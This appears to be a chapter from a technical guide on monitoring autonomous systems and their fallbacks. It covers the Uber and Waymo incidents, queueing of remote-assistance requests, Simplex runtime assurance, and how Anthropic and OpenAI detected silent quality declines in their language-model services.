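The system had more than five seconds of sensor data, but each time it changed the woman's classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

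Uber had added the one-second suppression because engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began. If a crash was still unavoidable afterwards, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

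The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, but the shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis was 0.69 seconds. An alert at the start of the suppression would have come only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the operator looked up at almost that moment anyway. The late prediction therefore delayed the alert more than the one-second suppression did. An alert at first detection would have given most drivers enough time, but nothing yet indicated a collision, and alerting the operator to every vehicle beside the road would have made the alerts useless.

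The operator had a television show streaming on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards it, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to a timely alert, but her job also required her to notice dangers that did not trigger one.

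The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for failing to guard against it. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera that filmed the operator.

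Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, because their radar and braking commands might conflict with those of Uber's own system. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver had not responded, the car would have avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

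After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when the object is reclassified, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision.

### The San Francisco blackout

The operator at Tempe had one car to watch, but a remote operator may serve dozens of vehicles. This works only while few need help at once.

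On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that they created a backlog. Some cars waited for replies, which added to the congestion, and the company eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

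According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of a public hearing on the incident in March 2026, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge also slowed replies on Waymo's hotline for first responders, who then had trouble reaching anyone who could move the stalled cars.

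SFCTA reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That would be about half of the roughly 3,000 cars Waymo had in six cities two months later, so the figure may count stops rather than cars.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller outages. Each request was reasonable by itself, but one cause made a large part of the fleet send the same request at once.

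### How a queue gets out of hand

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose the delivery company has four operators who each take two minutes per request, so together they can clear 120 requests an hour. If 300 requests an hour arrive during a power cut, the queue grows by 180 an hour. After one hour, 180 robots are waiting, and a new request has to wait 180 ÷ 120 = 1.5 hours. After two hours, the wait is three hours.

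The queue also lasts longer than the power outage. If the power returns after one hour and new requests fall to 60 an hour, the operators shorten the queue by only 60 requests an hour, so they need three more hours to clear it.

Delays start even before requests exceed capacity, because requests arrive at random and some take longer than others. The table uses a standard queueing formula that assumes random arrivals and handling times that vary widely around two minutes:

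| Requests per hour | Share of operators' time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 90 | 75% | 1 minute |
| 108 | 90% | 4 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 9 minutes |
| 300 | 100% | Grows by 90 minutes every hour |

Increasing requests from 90 to 114 an hour, or by about a quarter, makes the wait nine times as long. A company that keeps its operators busy 95% of the time to save money has almost no spare capacity for a day with more requests than usual. The robot on the tram line, with 25 seconds to spare, would on average reach an operator in time only in the first row.

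Real queues can grow faster than this. Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests might have made delays spiral. Smith also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Each blocked car may send its own request, and an assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may try to move a car that can't leave until the one in front moves.

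Sorting requests by urgency protects the most serious cases. If 30 of the 300 hourly requests involve danger and the operators handle them first, these requests wait a minute or less. Routine requests wait longer because they share the remaining capacity of 90 an hour. One that arrives after the first hour waits about two hours instead of 90 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a triage system of this kind and given its hotline staff more training.

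Reducing the number of requests is more effective. If the company's robots could handle 70% of the dark crossings without asking, the 300 requests would fall to 90, and the average wait would be about a minute with the same four operators. Waymo also took this approach, with an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The risk is that cars will now proceed in some cases where a person would have told them to wait.

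Zoox wrote to Senator Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time, and will bring in more people or reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

Outsiders can't check whether any of these companies has enough staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The number working on the night of the blackout may have been different. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people could handle 8,400 an hour, or about one request per car every 21 minutes. Waymo told the senator in a letter that replies normally take seconds and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. But all seven companies in the senator's inquiry refused to disclose how often their staff step in, and at the hearing Waymo declined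 to say when it would increase its capacity.

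## Passing alerts to other systems and falling back automatically

When harm can come sooner than a person can respond, the monitor has to alert a machine that can act at once, and inform the operator afterwards. The remote operator in the tram line example needed about 65 seconds to notice an alert, understand it and act, but a delivery robot that travels at 1.5 metres a second and stops detecting a kerb three metres ahead will reach it in two seconds.

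Some alerts should go to machines even when there is plenty of time. The scheduler, the program that assigns parcels to the company's robots, needs an alert when a robot has slowed down. Having an operator type this in would only add delay and mistakes.

### What a status message contains

An alert sent to another program has to describe what the robot can no longer do, because the program can use only what the message contains. A person who reads "camera fault", by contrast, can open the camera view to find out more.

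| Field | Example | Use to the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Detecting kerbs | Ruling out tasks that depend on it |
| Extent of the decline | Range is 1 metre, normally 5 | Choosing a safe speed |
| Start | 14:00:00 | Rechecking anything the camera recorded since then |
| Certainty | 90% sure that the range is at least 1 metre | Deciding how much margin to add |
| Expiry | 14:00:03 | Discarding old information |

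Schubert and colleagues developed their process for agreeing on such messages in autotech.agil, a German research project in which about 40 institutions worked on four automated vehicles. Each performance indicator needs at least a description, a range of possible values and a unit, and they also found it useful to record the uncertainty. Without a range and a unit, a 4 sent to a planner could mean four metres or four out of ten.

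A system's stated confidence can be accurate on average but wrong in difficult conditions. In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) used 33,300 simulated drives to build a program that predicts how far a car with damaged steering or motors will stray from its planned path. The predicted ranges were meant to contain the actual deviation 90% of the time. With a single calibration for all roads, they contained it 94% of the time on straighter roads but only 85% on more curved ones. Calibrating the two groups separately brought both figures to between 90% and 91%.

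Because status messages expire, they work like heartbeats. The monitor repeats them even when nothing has changed, and the planner treats an expired message as a fault. Without an expiry time, if the monitor crashed, the planner would keep relying on the monitor's last report that kerb detection was normal.

How a receiver responds when messages stop can depend on its connection. The planner is on the robot, so a gap of a few seconds probably means something has broken, and the robot should stop. The scheduler receives messages over a mobile network that often drops out, so it might wait a minute, then stop assigning new parcels to the robot until messages resume.

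### Working out what a vehicle can still do

A report that one motor has failed doesn't tell a planner which manoeuvres are still safe. Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems*, built a monitor that works this out for a vehicle from UNICARagil, the project that preceded autotech.agil. It has four steps:

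1. Components supply error signals and measurements, such as the uncertainty in the vehicle's estimated position.
2. The monitor converts these into degrees of belief that each component is good, probably good, probably bad or bad.
3. A Bayesian network combines the beliefs according to what depends on what. For example, "accelerate" depends on the four motors, while "decelerate" depends on the motors and the brakes.
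4. The network produces a score from 0 to 100% for the vehicle's control of its speed in each manoeuvre. The researchers suggest ruling out any manoeuvre that scores below 50%.

They tested the monitor in a simulation that used recorded data from the real vehicle, with added faults:

| Fault | Score for "accelerate" | Score for following a set speed |
|---|---|---|
| One motor fails | 63% | 54% |
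| Two motors fail | 37% | Below 34% |
| One motor fails, then the position becomes uncertain | 63% | 34% at worst |
| Two motors fail, then the position becomes uncertain | 37% | 27% at worst |

Under the 50% rule, the vehicle could continue after losing one motor but would have to stop in the other three cases. Stopping doesn't require acceleration, and because the vehicle also has hydraulic brakes, its score for "decelerate" never fell below 90%.

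The scores come from rules that experts wrote for a single scenario, a straight road at 50 kilometres an hour, and are not probabilities that a manoeuvre will succeed. The simulation also assumed flawless brakes. The researchers consider expert intuition an inadequate basis for releasing a safety-critical system.

Reuter and colleagues use a physical measurement instead. In their example, a car has about 75 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. With badly damaged steering, it is predicted to stray at most 45 centimetres in the gentlest lane change and 87 in the sharpest, so the car rejects the sharpest. If it rejects every manoeuvre, it stops in its lane. This method is easier to check against reality, although the researchers have tested it only in simulation.

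### Responses from mild to severe

The planner should choose the mildest response that makes the robot safe again.

| Response | In the delivery fleet | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Widen safety margins | The robot keeps a metre from the kerb instead of half a metre | It can't use narrow pavements |
| Switch to a spare component | A second camera takes over | The spare may have the same fault |
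| Reduce speed or tasks | The robot slows down and avoids crossing roads | Parcels arrive late |
| Hand over to a simple controller | A basic steering rule replaces the neural network | The robot can do less |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | The robot parks beside a wall | The delivery fails |
| Roll back the software | The fleet returns to last week's version | The fleet loses the update's improvements |

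In *A Surveillance and Safety System based on Performance Criteria and Functional Degradation*, Reschka, Böhmer and colleagues describe graded responses for Leonie, a Volkswagen test car designed to drive itself around the German city of Braunschweig. In one of their examples, each degree below 4°C takes a point off a score for road grip, and each lost point lowers the car's top speed by 0.1 metres a second, so at −6°C its top speed would be one metre a second lower. If the car's sensors can't detect objects in the next lane, it must not change lanes.

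A spare component helps only if it does not share the original fault. For example, two identical cameras behind the same muddy cover will fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicates remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design errors, which are common in learned components.

### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex arrangement pairs a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify, often a neural network, with a simple one that they can. A monitor switches control of the machine between them. Using such a monitor to keep an unverified controller within safe limits is called runtime assurance. The simple controller only has to keep the machine safe or return it to safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

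The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still stabilise the machine. Engineers therefore estimate the controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it will stabilise the machine. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this for a pendulum that a motor-driven arm balances upright. Their instability index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. When a push sent the pendulum towards instability under a neural network's control, the monitor switched to the simple controller, which restored the pendulum's balance. The monitor also checks that the network's commands are recent, so it treats a stalled network as a fault.

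The same researchers fitted a wheeled rover with a simple controller that limits the rover's speed to 1.5 metres a second near an obstacle and 1 metre a second when it gets closer, then stops it. An operator has to acknowledge the stop before the neural network can resume. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the controller ordered a stop within a tenth of a second.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested Simplex on a pavement robot with parcel delivery in mind. The robot had to stay within a metre of its path despite deliberate faults in its main controller. Before each command, the monitor predicted where the robot would be and switched if the simple controller might be unable to recover from there. In an idealised simulation, predicting 0.05 seconds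 ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, it was far from enough:

| Prediction time | Times the simple controller took over | Times the robot broke the limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 metres |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 metres |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 metres |

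The safety proof applied to a model that left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting further ahead compensated for this, but it also makes the monitor switch to the simple controller earlier, so the capable controller drives less. With a prediction time of 0.6 seconds and a neural network trained on human driving, the robot stayed within 41 centimetres of its path in three runs on an urban track. The simple controller took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most.

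### Stopping safely and rolling back

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Stopping immediately may not reduce that risk. Reschka and colleagues note that if Leonie's positioning system fails, emergency braking could be more dangerous than keeping the car under control in its lane until the system recovers. They therefore allow the car to take a fallback action only if it improves safety. A delivery robot that develops a fault on a tram line should move off the line before stopping if it can.

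A rollback replaces a new software version with the previous one. Deciding whether to roll back is easier if the company installs each update on a few robots first. Suppose it updates 20 robots in a fleet of 200. Those 20 make about 100 deliveries an hour and normally fail on two. If the update raises their failure rate to 20%, they will fail on about 20 in the first hour, while the other 180 robots carry on as usual. Comparing the two groups helps to rule out bad weather as the cause, and the update causes about 18 extra failed deliveries in that hour instead of the 180 it would have caused across the whole fleet. The company should test the rollback beforehand, because the old version may be unable to read maps or settings that the new one has changed. Each robot should also park before it switches versions.

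### One muddy camera and three receivers

Suppose mud splashes onto a robot's camera at 14:00, and the distance at which it can detect a kerb drops from five metres to one. The planner calculates a safe speed from the stopping distance:

**stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)**

With a reaction time of half a second and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 1.9 metres to stop from its usual speed of 1.5 metres a second. To stop within one metre, it can travel at no more than 1 metre a second. The planner sets the speed to 0.8 metres a second, which gives a stopping distance of 0.72 metres and leaves some margin.

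| Time | Receiver | Message | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:01 | Planner | Kerb detection range is 1 metre; expires in 2 seconds | Slows the robot and rules out road crossings |
| 14:00:02 | Scheduler | Top speed is 0.8 metres a second, no road crossings; expires in 1 minute | Gives the robot's next parcels to other robots |
| 14:00:02 | Operator | Camera obscured, robot has slowed; send someone to clean it or recall it before it reaches a crossing at 14:06 | None |
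| 14:02 | Second operator | The same alert, not yet acknowledged | None |
| 14:04 | Supervisor, by phone | The same alert, not yet acknowledged | None |
| 14:06 | All of them | Robot has parked beside a wall before the crossing | Someone collects it |

The company sets the escalation timer by working backwards from the crossing. Each person gets two minutes, almost twice the 65 seconds the operator needed in the tram line example. The final step has to run on the robot because a network fault could block every message to people.

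An acknowledgement shows only that someone has seen the alert. It should stop the alert from going to the next person, but the robot should still park at 14:06 unless it has received an instruction, because an operator could acknowledge the alert, turn to another robot and forget the first one.

### When the fallback causes harm

A false alarm can stop a healthy robot in a dangerous place. If a fleet of robots spends 2% of its travelling time on roads and false alarms stop ten robots a day, one will stop on a road about every five days. Letting a robot finish crossing before it stops would prevent most of these road stops, if its brakes and steering still work.

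A shared cause can stop many robots at once, as when the San Francisco blackout stranded Waymo's cars. If a faulty update makes all 200 monitors report a blocked camera, four operators who spend two minutes on each robot will need 100 minutes to restart the fleet. The scheduler can reduce the risk by staggering updates and non-urgent self-tests, but it should never override a safety stop.

Automatic responses can also interfere with each other. Jäger and colleagues used two simple controllers, a slower one that could recover from more situations and a faster one. With a prediction time of 0.5 seconds, each kept the robot within 0.94 metres of its path when used alone. When the monitor could switch between them, the robot strayed by up to 1.11 metres. In the delivery fleet, the scheduler might move a slow robot's parcels to healthy robots, then move them again when those robots' batteries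 run low. A limit on how often a parcel can change robots would break this loop.

A robot can also switch back and forth between modes when a measurement hovers near a threshold. If it slows whenever its detection range falls below two metres and speeds up whenever the range exceeds two, small variations could change its speed several times a minute. The remedy is hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. The robot might slow below two metres but return to full speed only above three. Nesti and colleagues' monitor takes control from the neural network when the instability index reaches 1 and returns it only when the index falls below 0.1.

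If the gap is too wide, the robot can stay slow unnecessarily. For example, if a scratched lens limits the range to 2.8 metres, the robot will stay slow until someone replaces the lens, even though 2.8 metres is enough for full speed. Some systems also gain little from a wider gap. Jäger and colleagues varied the gap in simulation and found no consistent effect on how far the robot strayed.

### What the standards require

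SAE's levels of driving automation distinguish between cars that can ask a driver to take over and those that must reach a minimal risk condition by themselves. For cars with a driver, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping requires the car to intensify its takeover request within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the first request unless there is a severe failure.

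The UN adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules require manufacturers to have their safety management audited and to continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026).

Reporting rules can miss vehicles that stop in unsafe places. In April 2026, SAE commented on a draft that required manufacturers to report when a vehicle failed to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the draft's term for a safe fallback state. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes SAE's comment that the draft did not require a report when a vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe location, and did not define what made a location unsafe. A manufacturer following that draft could have left a car that stopped on a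 tram line out of its reports.

FAA rules require airliners to give each pilot a visible and audible warning when the autopilot disengages. In normal conditions, disengaging it must cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard first published in 2017, describes runtime assurance for aircraft, in which a monitor can keep a complex function within safe limits by switching to a simpler recovery function when necessary.

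## Language-model services whose users noticed the decline first

A fallback can start only after a monitor has detected a problem. In two documented episodes at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, users noticed a decline that the company's own tests had missed. Language-model services are prone to silent failures, and most requests have no single right answer to check the output against.

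### Three overlapping bugs in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and sells access both directly and through Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in this infrastructure:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
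| Engineers misconfigured some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A software update exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | The likeliest next word sometimes disappeared from consideration | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let Claude handle much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they balanced work between servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

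Misrouting affected some users much more than others because a user whose first request went to the wrong server usually had follow-up requests sent there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

The compiler bug was the hardest to reproduce. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of text) and picks one at random from the most likely. A fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. Engineers removed a workaround from December 2024 that had been hiding the bug, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

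Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints difficult to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with a routine change made that day. Detailed user reports helped the company identify and isolate the bugs, according to *Model output quality* (2025) on its status page.

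The company had been running evaluations, which are sets of scored test tasks, but it admits that it relied too heavily on noisy ones. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can pass a test despite a fault. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random inconsistency.

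Anthropic promised to develop evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions, and to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

### Why the average barely moved

The number of test tasks needed to detect a decline rises steeply as the decline gets smaller. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates this number with a standard approximation. For two separate groups of tasks, one before the change and one after, it is:

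**tasks in each group ≈ 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates before and after. The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If success falls from 70% to 67%, the company needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2211) ÷ 0.03², or about 3,800 tasks in each group.

Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose those requests succeeded 35% of the time instead of 70%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average success rate would fall by only 0.008 × 35 = 0.28 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 420,000 tasks in each group. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, the average would have fallen by 5.6 points, which about 1,100 tasks in each group could have detected. The test tasks would have had to pass through the same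 routing as users' requests, since tasks sent straight to a healthy server could not reveal the fault.

On the same assumption, a user stuck on the wrong server would see their success rate halve and could notice the drop within a few dozen tasks.

The formula may also be optimistic, because it treats every task as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that rewordings of one question are not independent, and cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Compensating for an error of that size would take roughly three to six times as many tasks.

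### Detecting the decline with fewer tasks

The company can reduce these numbers by comparing slices of its traffic, such as the requests handled by each group of servers. If it sends test tasks to the misconfigured servers and to normal ones, it compares 35% with 70% and needs only 28 tasks in each group. If it doesn't know which servers to suspect, it could run about 60 tasks on each of 50 groups, or 3,000 in all, with a stricter limit to allow for the 50 comparisons. The slices have to match the fault, because comparing servers would not reveal a fault that affects only long conversations.

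Another method, pairing, gives the same tasks to the old and new versions and compares the results task by task. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a test that McNemar published in 1947. The test uses only the tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails. If the versions are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the one that succeeds on such a task.

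Suppose the old version solves 700 of 1,000 tasks and the new one solves 670. If each version was given a different set of tasks, a fall at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. If both were given the same tasks, and the new version did worse on 65 and better on 35, the chance of a result at least that bad would be the same as the chance of getting at least 65 heads in 100 coin tosses, which is less than 0.2%.

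The number of paired tasks needed is approximately:

**tasks ≈ 7.85 × share of outcomes that differ ÷ (fall in success rate)²**

The table compares the three approaches, assuming that paired outcomes differ on 10% of tasks:

| Comparison | Everyone's success falls from 70% to 67% | 0.8% of requests succeed half as often |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks before and after | 3,800 in each group | 420,000 in each group |
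| The same tasks before and after | 870, each run twice | 100,000, each run twice |
| Affected servers against normal ones | No gain | 28 in each group |

Pairing helps more when fewer outcomes differ. If only 2% differ, the number of tasks needed falls from 100,000 to 20,000. Some outcomes differ even when the model hasn't changed, because computers round numbers slightly differently. When Kübler and colleagues reran a small model on 25,282 tasks with an identical setup, 1.3% of the outcomes differed. Different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Their tests correctly raised no alarm in any of these cases.

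The tests did flag a version of the same model that stored some intermediate results less precisely, which lowered its accuracy by 0.79 percentage points. They also flagged a 0.29-point fall in a larger model's accuracy. That second detection was partly luck, because by the paper's formula, its main test would detect a true fall of that size, with that many tasks, only about 65% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping tasks that are unlikely to reveal a difference. They ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some added randomness, and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Removing these almost halved the question set but kept 86 to 89% of the differences between the original model and two altered versions.

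When good test questions are scarce, a company can ask each one repeatedly. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging 36 answers per question made it possible to detect an effect about a quarter as large as with one answer per question. Getting the same gain by adding questions would take about 17 times as many.

Testing for a specific symptom can require even fewer answers. Suppose a fault puts stray Thai or Chinese characters into one English answer in 1,000, compared with one in 100,000 normally, and makes those answers useless. The average success rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, which would take about 6.7 million tasks in each group to detect. A program that scans 5,000 answers for the characters and raises an alert if it finds three or more would detect the fault about 87% of the time, with roughly one false alarm in 50,000 scans. It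 could scan real answers that nobody had checked for correctness, but it would detect only symptoms that someone had thought to look for.

A company that repeats any of these tests every day also needs the corrections for continuous checking described earlier.

### Three product changes in 2026

The second episode involved no fault in the model or in the servers that ran it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

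| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after a break | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| A limit on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | One evaluation dropped by 3% |

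The second change was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a Claude Code session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the company's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One experiment suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

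Each deletion also made the service process text again instead of reusing a stored copy, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. This reprocessing was probably easier to measure than forgetfulness. A monitor that tracked how often returning users' sessions reused stored text might have detected the bug without evaluating any answers.

The third change added a line to the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives with every request. It told Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal tests found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider range of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic does not state how many tasks that evaluation included or whether the 3% means percentage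 points. With enough evaluations, a score will eventually drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when both models' scores drop.

Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning slightly lowered the model's intelligence, the first of three problems covered in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. The company decided that faster answers were worth it, but users disagreed. The article concludes that internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three problems, which seems too harsh for the first, because Anthropic had detected the decline but misjudged how much it mattered to users.

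As in 2025, Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints apart from normal variation. It credits users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online. InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 actions and found that Claude had shifted from researching code before editing it to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of the audit's claims, but the symptoms closely match the three causes.

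Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public. It also promised to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to test and gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence over a trial period. Its 2025 promise of continuous evaluation would have helped little here if the tests sent tasks directly to the model, bypassing Claude Code.

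### OpenAI's search for a decline

OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex, its programming agent. Public complaints increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, although neither the company's own use nor its main product measures showed a problem. The Codex team describes its investigation in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). The team moved all staff to the same setup as outside users and changed its feedback tool so it could trace a complaint to the hardware that had handled the conversation.

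The investigation found no single large cause. Tests on each type of hardware showed that some older machines performed slightly worse, and the team removed them. A bug made Codex switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also became less accurate each time it summarised a long conversation to free up space, and a growing share of sessions relied on these summaries. Some users may therefore have been right that their results were getting worse, even though no component had deteriorated.

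The team missed at least one fault. Fitch, an outside developer, reports in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a version released on 1 October 2025 removed settings that some programs need to find fast mathematical software on the user's computer. Those programs then used much slower alternatives without reporting an error. In Fitch's test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239. OpenAI was monitoring response times and found that they had improved overall, but this slowdown affected a minority of users and happened on their own machines. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it the next day.

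### User reports as a signal

People still detect many faults in AI services before monitors do. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents it examined. The false alarm rate was 6.6% for these incidents and 11.0% for those that monitors detected. These rates cover only recorded incidents, so they don't measure how many raw complaints are justified.

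The total number of complaints can hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a service gets 1,000 complaints a day, then 0.8% of requests start going to the wrong servers and the users affected complain ten times as often. The total rises to 1,072. Chance alone moves it by about 32 in either direction, and a critical news story could add more than 72. But if each complaint includes a record of the servers involved, complaints about the faulty ones rise from eight to 80. Tracing feedback to hardware, as OpenAI did, makes this increase visible.

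Complaints also depend on someone watching the work. One user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but can go unnoticed in an automated process until three tasks later. A company that hears mostly from interactive users may miss faults that affect automated processes.

Customers can also monitor a service from outside. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single fragment of text and check whether the model's probabilities for it have shifted. This method can detect a change as small as one step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method for services that return only text, without probabilities. Both methods detect that a model has changed, but the change may be an improvement, so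 a customer would still have to test whether it did harm.

### AI agents that watch other software

Some companies now use AI agents to look for problems that fixed alerts miss. Anthropic (2026) reports that its engineers merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. The company assigns a Claude agent to each component of its new system for managing code, according to a passage quoted in *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026). Each agent checks its component's measurements and logs for anything strange. Anthropic also keeps its traditional alerts, but considers them one-dimensional compared with the agents, which can detect subtle and novel problems.

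Congdon, a software engineer, built a prototype that gives agents a more limited role. One agent reads a program's code and writes a plan for monitoring it, an ordinary program carries out the plan, and another agent investigates anything the monitoring finds. Congdon reports cleaner signals and much lower costs than when one agent does everything, but gives no error rates.

Another Anthropic team uses an agent to respond to failures in the systems that test and release its code. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that the agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The agent also filters alerts and decides which ones justify paging an engineer. In the article's opening example, a colleague rather than the agent noticed that about 44 tests were not running, and the agent then found the cause. The article reports that the agent's first explanation is sometimes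 wrong, but not how often.

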